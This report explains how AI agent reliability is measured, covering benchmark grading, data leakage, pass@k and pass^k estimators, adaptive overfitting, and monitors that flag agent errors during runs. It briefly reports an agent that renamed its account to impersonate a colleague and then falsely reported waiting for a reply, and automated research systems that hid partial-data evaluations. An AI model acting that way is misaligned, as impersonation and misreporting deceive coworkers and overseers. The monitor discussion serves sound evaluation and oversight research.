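# Measuring the reliability of AI agents on benchmark tasks: success rates, validation accuracy and the time taken to detect errors

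## What a benchmark records when an agent works on a task

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and chooses its next action. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of grading them, which lets researchers compare agents. Companies and research groups use agents to write software, analyse data and run machine-learning experiments, often for hours without supervision, so they need to know how reliable the work is. To assess this, researchers measure how often an agent succeeds, how well the models it builds score on data held back for checking, and how long mistakes go unnoticed. A single piece of work can yield all three measurements.

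### From instruction to grade

The example and its figures are invented, but it has the same parts as a real benchmark. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. Each task consists of a description, a dataset, grading code and a snapshot of the competition's leaderboard.

In the invented task, a factory wants to predict which of its machines will break down within a month. The agent receives a written description and two files of 4,000 rows each. Every row lists one machine's sensor readings and a label, "broke down" or "did not". A third file has rows without labels, and the agent has to predict the missing labels. Only the benchmark's grading code has access to them. To pass, the agent must get 81% of them right.

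A language model cannot open files or run programs by itself. The software around it that supplies tools, memory and the loop of steps is the scaffold; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, define it as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model do such tasks. A score on a benchmark belongs to the model and the scaffold together, and the same model in a different scaffold is, for purposes of measurement, a different agent. One attempt at one task is a run, and the recorded sequence of its steps is a trajectory. (Vocabulary varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, has "trial" for a run and "transcript" for a trajectory.)

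In steps 1 to 3 the agent reads the description and looks at the files. In step 4 it writes a script that sets aside a random fifth of the rows in the first file and trains a model on the other 3,200. In step 5 it runs the script, and the trained model correctly labels 79% of the 800 rows set aside. This percentage is the validation accuracy. The agent then changes the script, trains again, and keeps the change if the validation accuracy goes up.

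Several research set-ups use this loop. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), an agent edits a training script, trains a model, asks for feedback from validation data and chooses its next attempt. The software that runs the experiment holds back a further set of data. The program tested in *Agent Laboratory* (2025) scores its code on a random 20% of the training data, and only the best version goes on to the real test set.

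At step 20 the agent writes its predictions to a file and submits it. The grader compares the file with the hidden labels and computes the test score. In the factory task, it then checks the score against the 81% mark to decide whether the attempt succeeded. MLE-bench's grading code instead checks whether the submission would have earned at least a bronze medal on the original competition's leaderboard, and the headline figure is the percentage of attempts that earn a medal.

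Anthropic distinguishes three types of grader (code, language models and people) and advises developers to choose according to the task. A grader of any type can assess the result, the steps the agent took to reach it, or both. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so a grader that assesses results checks the database. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, grades only results. Its tests check the final state of the machine, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure as a Process* that the agent earns no credit for intermediate steps.

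### Three things called validation

The 79% at step 5 measures the model that the agent built, a small program that only handles sensor readings, while the success rate measures the agent. A model with 95% validation accuracy may still miss the pass mark on an easy task, and 60% may be enough on a hard one. MLE-bench keeps the two measures separate by requiring predictions to come from a model distinct from the agent. The agent may not fill in labels from its own knowledge.

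Benchmark designers also use the term validation split, or development split, for a set of whole tasks on which developers adjust prompts and scaffolds before reporting results on other tasks. Chan and colleagues provide seven extra competitions so that developers do not tune their agents to the 75 used for scoring. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses separate tasks for training, validation and testing to evaluate a method that predicts whether an agent will recover from an error. The score on such a validation split can be a success rate.

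Validation can also mean checking work, as engineers use the word. Official documents on AI use it this way in the phrase "test, evaluation, verification, and validation", as in the draft framework described in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, a 2026 notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). NIST, the US standards agency behind that draft, is also developing automated tools that run inside an agent's workflow and look for errors in its outputs. MLE-bench uses the word more narrowly. Its "validation server" checks only that a submission file has the right format and returns no score, so an agent whose file passes learns nothing about the accuracy of its submission.

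From here on, "validation score" means the score of a model that the agent built, on data kept out of that model's training.

### An error at step 6

At step 6 the agent appends the second file to the first. This is reasonable, because more data usually helps. But the agent does not check for duplicates, and 1,000 rows occur in both files. The combined table has 8,000 rows, of which 7,000 are distinct.

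The script again sets aside a random fifth of the rows for validation, now 1,600. A quarter of all rows belong to an identical pair, and when one of these rows is set aside, its partner lands in the training data about four times out of five. So about 1,600 × ¼ × ⅘ = 320 validation rows have an exact copy in the training data. If the model memorises its training data closely, it gets all 320 of these rows right. It also gets 80% of the other 1,280 right, or 1,024, for a total of 1,344 out of 1,600, which is 84%.

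The agent sees validation accuracy rise from 79% to 84% and attributes the increase to the second file. On machines that were not in the model's training data, accuracy has risen from 79% to 80%. The generalization gap is the difference between the validation score of 84% and the 80% that the model will score on the hidden test data.

The inflated number does harm mainly because the agent uses it to choose between models. At step 13 the agent tries a smoother model that memorises less and gets 81% of new rows and 85% of the copies right. Its validation score is 0.8 × 81 + 0.2 × 85 = 81.8%. This is lower than the earlier model's 84%, so the agent drops the better model and later submits the worse one, which scores 80% when graded, one percentage point below the pass mark.

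Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage, and *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) lists duplicate samples as one recognised form of it. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a case in which people made the same mistake, letting identical vectors, recorded from inside a language model, into both the training and held-out data. A classifier could then reach high accuracy by matching copies. Keeping every group of duplicates on one side of the split fixed this, and would work for the factory too.

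The story contains both an error and a failure. This report follows Zhao and colleagues in using "error" for a problematic step and "failure" for the final outcome of a run. Other researchers use "error" for the state that the step leaves behind. Duan and colleagues define it as an incorrect system state that may lead to failure, and Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add the older engineering term "fault" for its cause. In their terms, joining the files without checking is the fault, and the table with its copies is the error, which persists until something removes it.

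Errors do not always cause a run to fail. The same run would have passed with a pass mark of 79%, despite the copies. An agent can also correct a mistake before submitting. It is therefore hard to estimate how many errors an agent makes from its success rate, or how many runs will fail from its error count, unless someone has established which errors caused failures.

### Who notices, and how late

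Detection latency is the gap between an error and the moment someone or something flags it. The copied rows might be discovered in several ways. In the table below, each training run takes ten minutes and costs one dollar, while the other steps take seconds and cost almost nothing.

| What flags the copied rows | When | Steps since the error | Time since the error | Money spent since the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
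| The agent, by counting distinct rows | Step 8 | 2 | 10 minutes | $1 |
| A monitor reading the run | Step 12 | 6 | 30 minutes | $3 |
| The grader, through a low test score | After step 20 | 14 | 70 minutes | $7 |
| A later reader of the trajectory | Three weeks on | The run has no more steps | Three weeks | $7, plus any work built on the result |

The table omits one candidate, an error message, because duplicate rows don't make the script crash. If the agent had misspelled a column name, the script would have crashed and shown an error message within the same step. Leakage may not produce any explicit error during training, which *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* gives as a reason why it is hard to detect.

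The agent is well placed to notice a problem, since it has access to its own recent actions and may flag a jump of five points as suspicious, but it may also miss the error. A monitor is a separate program or model that reads a run in progress and raises an alarm. Duan and colleagues describe such a detector as a function that takes the task's goal and the trajectory up to step *t*, and returns 1 if it flags an error and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues' detector similarly gives a language model only the opening steps of a run, without the outcome. In the factory task, a monitor could read the script and detect that no line removes duplicates.

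The grader runs only after the agent has finished, and its output is of little use to the developer. It gives a score of 80% and a verdict but does not mention step 6, and the run would have passed if the pass mark had been lower. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) similarly argues that a system that monitors commercial agents by their final success cannot detect that a run is heading for failure until it has failed. The paper recommends checking individual steps wherever this takes few resources.

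People can also find flaws in an evaluation by reading its records afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues discovered through such a review that one of their scaffolds, for a benchmark of customer-service tasks, had data leakage. They had already paid for the runs and had to exclude the scaffold from their analysis. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes automated systems that wrote research papers without disclosing that the evaluation had used only part of the data, or newly generated data. This was visible in the logs. Evaluators at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation review trajectories with the help of AI tools to find flaws in their own measurements, as the center's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains. All these reviews depend on someone having kept and released the material. *SemPipes* (2026) notes that most machine-learning benchmarks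 do not publish the final code that agents wrote, so outsiders can hardly tell whether leakage has affected the results.

A run can be measured in steps, clock time or money, and the choice of unit matters. Steps are easy to count and make runs comparable, but a step that lists a directory counts the same as one that trains a model for ten minutes, and after submission there are no more steps to count. Clock time depends on the hardware. A measure in money leaves out damage to anything outside the run. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but the events that mattered were two changes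 to the outside world, the renamed account and the misdirected message.

Detecting an error is also separate from correcting it. In a travel-booking run from Duan and colleagues, the agent clicks the browser's address bar at step 3 when it meant to click the departure field. It recognises the problem at step 5, two steps after the mistake, and gets back to the airline's page at step 8, five steps after the mistake. Some annotators of failed runs also mark the step after which the agent never recovered, because an alarm after that point can still save money but can't prevent the failure.

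### Success on average and reliability

The factory run produced one result, a fail. Results from many runs or tasks give a success rate, which is only part of a measure of reliability. NIST uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", which requires much more than a high average success rate.

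Two agents can each pass 70 out of 100 tasks in a single run of a benchmark but fail in different ways. Agent A fails the same 30 tasks every time, while agent B has a 70% chance of passing each task on every run. Agent A's users can identify the tasks it fails and give them to someone else, but agent B's users have no such set of tasks to avoid, because it may fail a task it passed the day before. Only repeated runs can distinguish the two agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument to NIST and recommends running each task several times as a basic requirement.

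The Princeton researchers divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In the factory example, consistency is whether the agent would get the same result tomorrow from the same files, and robustness is whether the result would change if someone reworded the description or reordered the columns. An agent is predictable if its stated confidence is lower in the runs that go wrong. Safety is about how bad a failure is. A success rate counts a model one point under the pass mark and a deleted sensor database as one failed run each, though the deletion is much worse for the factory. How much these four properties matter depends on how the agent is used. The Princeton researchers also note that an agent that is right nine times in ten may work well under a person who checks its work but be unfit to run alone.

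### Research without an answer key

The example depends on labels that identify which machines had broken down. The factory already knew this, but the benchmark did not give the labels to the agent.

If the agent had been asked to find out *why* the machines break down, it could still have trained models with high validation accuracy, but a model can predict breakdowns well from a sensor that has nothing to do with their cause. No file contains the right explanation to check the agent's answer against. Anthropic observes that the quality of research can only be judged relative to the task, that experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and that longer and more open-ended outputs leave more room for mistakes. It advises combining partial checks of whether the sources support the claims, whether the report covers the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative.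 A language model can apply such a rubric if people regularly compare its grades with those of experts.

Such checks are useful, but a report could pass all of them and still give a wrong explanation. To grade the explanation, someone has to test it, which means repeating some of the research. The success rate also now depends on whose judgement counts as success. Detection latency is affected too, because the hidden test score was the only detector in the table that was certain to trigger. Without it, nothing at the end of the run would contradict the 84%, and the copied rows would remain until someone read the code or tried to repeat the finding.

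## What probability theory says about success, selection and delay

Researchers compute success rates, validation scores and detection delays from a limited number of runs, data rows and steps, so all three depend partly on luck. Probability theory makes it possible to work out how large an effect to expect from luck and whether it raises or lowers the number. Most of the results below need no data from real agents because they follow from a few assumptions, chiefly that runs, candidate models or steps are independent of one another. These results are hard to apply mostly because of those assumptions.

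### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *k* runs all succeed is *p*^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Averaging these over a benchmark's tasks gives pass^k ("pass hat k") and pass@k ("pass at k"), respectively. pass@k comes from code generation, where a model can write many candidate programs and tests can be used to find one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, introduced pass^k because a customer service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time.

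Agents A and B now both have a success rate of 60% on ten tasks. A always solves the same six, while B has a 60% chance of solving each task on each run. With five runs per task, A's pass^5 and pass@5 are both 0.60, because its results are the same in every run. B's pass^5 is 0.6^5, or about 0.08, and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 0.99. A developer will therefore choose B based on pass@5 alone, but A based on pass^5 alone.

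The better choice depends on whether there is a way to identify a successful run. If a test suite can discard B's failed attempts, the user can achieve the 0.99 success rate. Without such a check, the user has five answers and does not know which to trust. Taking the majority answer helps only a little. On a question with two possible answers, B's majority would be right about 68% of the time. Open-ended research usually has no test suite, so a high pass@k means only that at least one of the k attempts is probably good.

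Nobody knows *p* for a real agent. What researchers have is *n* recorded runs of a task, of which *c* succeeded, and the obvious shortcut is to put *c*/*n* into the formulas in place of *p*. On average this gives the wrong answer. For agent B with five runs, the shortcut gives an average pass^5 of 0.19, more than twice the true 0.08, because tasks with a lucky four or five successes raise the average by more than unlucky tasks lower it. For pass@5 it gives 0.94 when the truth is 0.99. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports this underestimate of pass@k and avoids it by counting. Choose *k* of the *n* recorded runs at random, without putting any back, and ask how often the choice contains a success. The same counting works for pass^k:

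pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For example, four runs with three successes make six pairs. Three of the pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1. Both formulas need at least *k* runs, and both are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average however many runs there are. This matters because studies differ greatly in how many runs they use. *PythonSaga* (2024) mentions one project that drew 200 samples per problem from open-source models and 20 from models available only through an API.

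Real agents fall between A and B. On *E-Bench* (2026), a set of tool-use tasks in product software, the best model, Kimi-K3, had an average success rate of 73.8%, a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, as B does, its pass@3 would have been 98% and its pass^3 40%.

### A score for consistency alone

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that the tasks are too hard for it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a measure called outcome consistency. This is the average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the observed share of successes on a task. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), which has a maximum of 0.25 at *p* = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which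 equals (2*p* − 1)². A task that the agent solves half the time therefore scores 0. Agent A scores 1 on every task, and agent B scores 0.2², or 0.04.

An agent that never solves anything also scores 1 on consistency. This is deliberate, since the measure is supposed to be independent of ability, but it means that an agent's consistency on a task falls from 1 to 0 when it goes from never solving the task to solving it half the time. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency, and tasks that the small models never solve may account for part of this.

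*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate instead. The ratio is the chance that an agent which has just solved a randomly chosen task will also solve it on the next *k* − 1 runs. For *k* = 5, the ratio is 1 for agent A and 0.13 for agent B. It is undefined for an agent that always fails, because it would be zero divided by zero.

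Measured outcome consistency is also too high on average when there are few runs. With five runs, (2*p̂* − 1)² can only be 0.04, 0.36 or 1. For B's tasks, it takes these values 58%, 34% and 9% of the time, so its expected average is 0.23, although the true value is 0.04. If the true consistency is *C* and each task has *K* runs, the expected measurement is *C* + (1 − *C*)/*K*. The bias therefore shrinks as an agent becomes more consistent, and reaches zero when *C* = 1.

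Rabanser and colleagues use five runs per task, so an agent with a true consistency of 0 would have a measured consistency of about 0.20. The order of agents within such a study is still right on average, because the same formula applies to all of them. However, results from a study with five runs can't be safely compared with results from one with twenty unless they are corrected. Multiplying the measured average by the number of runs, *K*, subtracting 1 and dividing by *K* − 1 removes the bias, and turns B's expected 0.232 back into 0.04.

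### How far off a success rate can be

An agent's success rate on 100 tasks estimates its success rate on the larger population of tasks that the benchmark represents. The standard error is the typical size of the gap between the two. For *N* independent tasks and a success rate of *p*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which is 4.9 percentage points for a 60% success rate on 100 tasks. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from roughly 50% to 70%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tasks.

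Comparing two agents on the same tasks gives a more precise result than these wide intervals suggest. If one agent solves 66 of 100 tasks and another solves 60 of a separate 100, the six-point difference has a standard error of 6.8 points and is weak evidence that the first agent is better. If they instead attempt the same 100 tasks and disagree on only ten, of which the first agent solves eight and the second two, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the same difference is stronger evidence. Tasks that both agents solve, or both fail, give no information about which is better, and pairing the results removes the noise those tasks would otherwise add.

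Correlation between runs of the same task increases the standard error of a success rate. Suppose agents A and B each run ten tasks five times, giving 50 results apiece. Treating the 50 as independent gives a standard error of 6.9 points. This is correct for B, but A's five runs of a task always agree, so A has only ten independent results and a standard error of 15.5 points. With *m* results in each group and a correlation of *ρ* between results in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, repeatedly sampling the same items can more than triple the standard error, a figure it attributes to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Ten runs per task would produce an increase of this size for an agent like A.

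Results on different tasks can also be correlated. If a benchmark takes five tasks from each of 20 codebases, an agent that cannot install one codebase will fail all five of its tasks. A correlation of 0.5 within each codebase raises the standard error from 4.9 points to 8.5.

The larger standard error for agent A measures uncertainty about its success rate on other tasks of the same kind. Its success rate on the ten benchmark tasks is certain, since A will solve the same six if it runs again. Which of these two rates matters depends on the use, and the standard error is only useful for other tasks if the benchmark resembles a random sample of the tasks the agent will meet. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents have no fixed distribution of demands over which anyone could compute a failure rate. This is especially true of research, where the next question often depends on the last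 answer. A narrow interval on a benchmark is therefore no evidence that the success rate carries over to open-ended work.

### The best of a hundred scores

An agent that builds models usually tries many and keeps the one with the highest validation score. Suppose it trains 100 models, each with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and scores each on 1,000 validation rows. Each score has a standard error of about 1.26 points. If the scores are independent, the highest will on average be about 83.2%, or 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy. The agent will then report about 83% for a model that averages 80% on new data. Each score is an unbiased estimate on its own, and the gap of about three points comes entirely from selecting the highest one.

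| Candidates, each with a true accuracy of 80% | Expected best score on 1,000 rows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.9% |
| 100 | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of rows. With 10,000 rows, the best of 100 candidates would score about 81%.

Selection is still worth doing when the candidates differ in true accuracy. If true accuracies vary around 80% with the same spread as the noise, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates will score about 84.5% and have a true accuracy of about 82.2%, so about half of its apparent gain over the 80% average is real.

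In practice, the candidates are rarely independent. When an agent edits one script a hundred times, the resulting models mostly fail on the same rows. A lucky set of rows therefore raises all their scores together, so selecting the best model gains less from chance. If the chance parts of the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the expected best score falls from 83.2% to about 81%. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) found such correlation in a Kaggle competition on photo quality. When they repeatedly split the private test data at random, the scores of the 50 leading submissions tended to rise or fall together. They attributed this to related classifiers that fail on roughly the same labels.

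The same arithmetic applies when developers choose between agents. If ten scaffolds each have a true success rate of 60% on 100 independent tasks, and their results are independent of each other, the best result will average about 67.5%. A developer who publishes only that result overstates the agent's success rate by more than seven points on average, without breaking any benchmark rule. Developers can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on separate development tasks, such as the seven extra competitions in MLE-bench.

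### When earlier scores shape the next candidate

The 83.2% figure applies when the agent could have written down all 100 candidates in advance. An agent in a loop instead looks at each score before deciding what to try next. Each new candidate builds on the last one that scored well, including whatever luck that one had, so luck can accumulate from step to step. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of data.

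Blum and Hardt use an attack on a competition leaderboard to show how much repeated submissions can inflate a score. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority vote of the kept lists for each label. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 400 random lists and 4,000 hidden labels, the vote should score about 57%, while the luckiest single list would reach only about 52%. On other data, the vote is no more accurate than a coin toss. The inflation grows like √(*k*/*n*) for *k* submissions and *n* labels, much faster than the √((log *k*)/*n*) from picking the best of *k* fixed candidates.

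The attack is a worst case, since no sensible research agent submits random labels. Bertran and colleagues also note that years of reusing machine-learning benchmarks have caused surprisingly little overfitting. But nobody can tell from a validation score alone whether the search behind it was closer to the worst case or to harmless reuse.

One remedy is to control what the analyst can learn from the validation data (the "holdout"). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst scores without giving direct access to the holdout. For each model, it compares the score on the training data with the score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, and the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised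 threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget, *B*. When the budget runs out, it returns no more scores.

Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to lie within a chosen tolerance of the true value, as long as the analyst has submitted fewer than *B* models that overfit the training data. The total number of models can grow exponentially with the number of holdout rows, provided that *B* grows more slowly than the square of the number of rows. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, identifies this limit on "bad" hypotheses as the main restriction.

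With its constants, the theorem requires about 69 million holdout rows for 1,000 models, a budget of ten, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence. The method may well work with far fewer, and Dwork and colleagues illustrate it with a simulation, but the theorem provides no guarantee for an agent with 1,000 validation rows.

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, tries to keep only the best score so far accurate, rather than the score of every submission. It releases a new score when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeats the old one, so participants never see small fluctuations. For *k* submissions scored on *n* rows, the error of the best score is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), even if each submission depends on all the earlier answers. No method can do better than the order of √(log *k*/*n*). The Ladder's narrower goal lets it avoid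 a known barrier. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than *n*² adaptive questions about *n* rows.

Blum and Hardt also recomputed the photo competition's leaderboard from 1,785 real submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings hardly changed. This suggests that the protection does little harm to honest participants, but the competition had little overfitting to begin with, so it did not test how well the protection works. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when participants have several accounts, the number of rows needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who runs 50 agents in parallel on the same validation data, and lets them share results, faces much the same problem.

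Bertran and colleagues' version of the Ladder returns only a single bit, "improved" or "not improved". An agent that makes 50 submissions can then reach its seventh improvement through about 14 million sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one model, so the agent has in effect chosen from a fixed list of 14 million candidates. The error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. With 5,000 validation rows and 95% confidence, the first model's score is within 2.4 points of its true value, and the seventh improvement's score is within 4.7.

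All these guarantees assume that the validation rows are independent draws from the population of interest and that the agent has not trained on them. The copied rows in the factory example break this assumption. A Ladder applied to those rows would still have reported 84%, because accuracy on them really did rise well above 79%.

### Alarms that come early and alarms that come often

Detection has its own theory, which began with factory inspection. A machine produces good parts until, at some unknown moment, it goes out of adjustment. An inspector who sees the parts one by one wants to stop the machine soon after that moment but not before it. E. S. Page, a British statistician, proposed a rule for this in 1954. In 1971 Gary Lorden, an American mathematician, defined the best rule as the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case, among all rules whose false alarms are at least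 a given time apart on average.

Page's rule keeps a running total. Each observation adds to the total if it is more likely after the change than before, and subtracts from it if less likely. The total never goes below zero, and an alarm sounds when it crosses a threshold. Lorden showed that this rule is close to the best possible when false alarms have to be rare.

A developer could apply the rule to an agent by using a monitor that marks suspicious steps. Suppose the monitor marks 5% of steps in sound work and 30% of steps after an error. Each marked step then adds ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79 to the total, and each unmarked step subtracts 0.31. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the average delay is roughly 21 steps. For one per 10,000, it is roughly 28. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about seven steps of delay. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both false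 alarms and delay, but a better monitor can. If the monitor marked 60% of steps after an error, while still marking 5% of steps in sound work, the delay at one false alarm per 1,000 steps would be about six steps.

Agent runs fit the theory imperfectly. A maladjusted machine goes on producing bad parts, so evidence accumulates while the inspector waits. An agent's error may be visible only briefly. In the factory run, the script at step 6 and the jump in accuracy after it were suspicious, but the later steps looked like ordinary work, so waiting longer would not have helped. The steps of a run also depend on one another, and no one has an exact description of how sound work looks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend choosing a detection method according to how much harm false alarms and late detection each cause. They describe a practical approach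 in which a risk score is trained and calibrated, and a sequential test is then applied to it.

A simpler kind of monitor sets a threshold for every step and raises the alarm the first time a score crosses it. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor of this kind, which scores the run after each step and compares the score with a calibrated threshold to predict whether the run will fail. A small false-alarm rate at each step can produce a large one over the whole run. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 60 steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45%. A developer who stops runs at the first alarm would lose almost half of the sound 60-step runs and 87% of the sound 200-step runs.

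Losing no more than 5% of sound runs to false alarms over 60 independent steps requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% per step. But the steps are probably not independent. With a rate of 1% per step, the monitor would stop only 1% of sound runs if it raised an alarm at every step of those runs and never in the others. It would stop 45% if the steps were independent, and slightly more if an alarm at one step made alarms at other steps less likely. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on complete runs.

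They also need to know how common errors are. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs contain an error and that the monitor catches 15 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 45%, it also stops 36 of the 80 runs without errors, so only 15 of its 51 alarms are genuine. People who have to check each alarm by hand may soon stop checking.

### Errors that nobody flags

The average delay is easy to compute over the errors that a monitor detects, but the errors it misses have no delay. If researchers leave out the missed errors, the worse monitor can have the shorter average delay.

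Suppose there are 100 runs of 60 steps, each with one error at step 10. A narrow monitor detects only one obvious kind of error. It flags ten of the 100 errors, each after one step, and misses the other 90. A broad monitor flags the same ten after one step, flags 80 more after 12 steps, and misses ten. The broad monitor does at least as well as the narrow one in every run, yet its average delay over detected errors is more than ten times as long.

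| | Narrow monitor | Broad monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Average delay, flagged errors only | 1 step | 10.8 steps |
| Average delay, missed errors counted to the end of the run | 45.1 steps | 14.7 steps |
| Errors still unflagged after 12 steps | 90% | 10% |

The third row gives each missed error a delay of 50 steps, the time from the error to the end of the run. This ranks the two monitors correctly, but the result depends on the length of the runs. The last row avoids this by using the share of errors still unflagged after a given number of steps. Plotting this share against the number of steps gives a survival curve, like those medical researchers use for patients. The methods behind these curves can handle runs of different lengths, provided a run's end point is unrelated to how hard its error was to detect. This condition fails when the error itself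 crashes the run.

The median delay over all errors, including missed ones, is a compact alternative. It is 12 steps for the broad monitor, but the narrow monitor has no median because it flags fewer than half of the errors. Each of these figures should be reported with the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm at every step has zero delay and misses nothing. In the example, an alarm before step 10 is a false alarm even though an error follows. Counting it as an early detection rewards monitors for raising alarms too readily.

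Delay counted in steps doesn't measure how much damage an error does, so Pan and colleagues suggest reporting the number of severe actions that a monitor missed, the burden of false alarms, the time to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions that the system stopped before they had any outside effect. The share stopped in time can matter more than any average, because even one step of delay is too long when an agent may delete a database.

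All this requires a list of the actual errors. Researchers can plant errors or have people read the trajectories and mark what went wrong, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and readers overlook things. Comparing the lists of two independent readers gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists, the second reader caught half of what the first one found. So the second reader's 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at 30, with five on neither list. This estimate is likely to be too low, because errors that are hard for one reader to see are usually hard for the other.

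In open-ended research, where no hidden test score ends the run, the 50 steps assigned to a missed error are only a lower bound on its delay.

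## Experiments that repeat and disturb the same task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University repeated and disturbed the same tasks with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA contains factual questions that require web browsing, file handling and calculation, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the answer key. The researchers used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation split and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

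### How the Princeton study disturbed its agents

Every agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team then changed one condition at a time and ran the tasks again. To vary the wording, they had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways that imitate real users, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences. To vary the environment, they changed the format of data and tools but not their content, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. To simulate unreliable infrastructure, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. After a run, they prompted the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.

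The fault test was milder than a 20% fault rate would be without retries. In the paper's pseudocode, the software retries a faulty call up to three times before it returns an error to the agent, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of all calls return an error. An agent that makes ten calls would see at least one error in roughly a fifth of its runs.

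The paraphrases may sometimes have changed the task. In one published example, from a stronger setting than the main results use, a customer's "3 checked bags" became three bags in total, without saying they would be checked. An agent that treats the two requests differently may have understood both correctly.

### Twelve measures

The team reduced the results to twelve measures that run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best score. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives these ranges for the 15 agents:

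| Measure | What it captures | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Same result in all five runs of a task | 0.55–0.87 |
| Action mix | Same types of action in each run | 0.77–0.90 |
| Action order | Same sequence of actions in each run | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resource consistency | Similar use of money, time and tool calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Fault robustness | Success kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
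| Environment robustness | Success kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Success kept when the wording changes | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence in successes than in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Compliance | Tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
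| Harm severity | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

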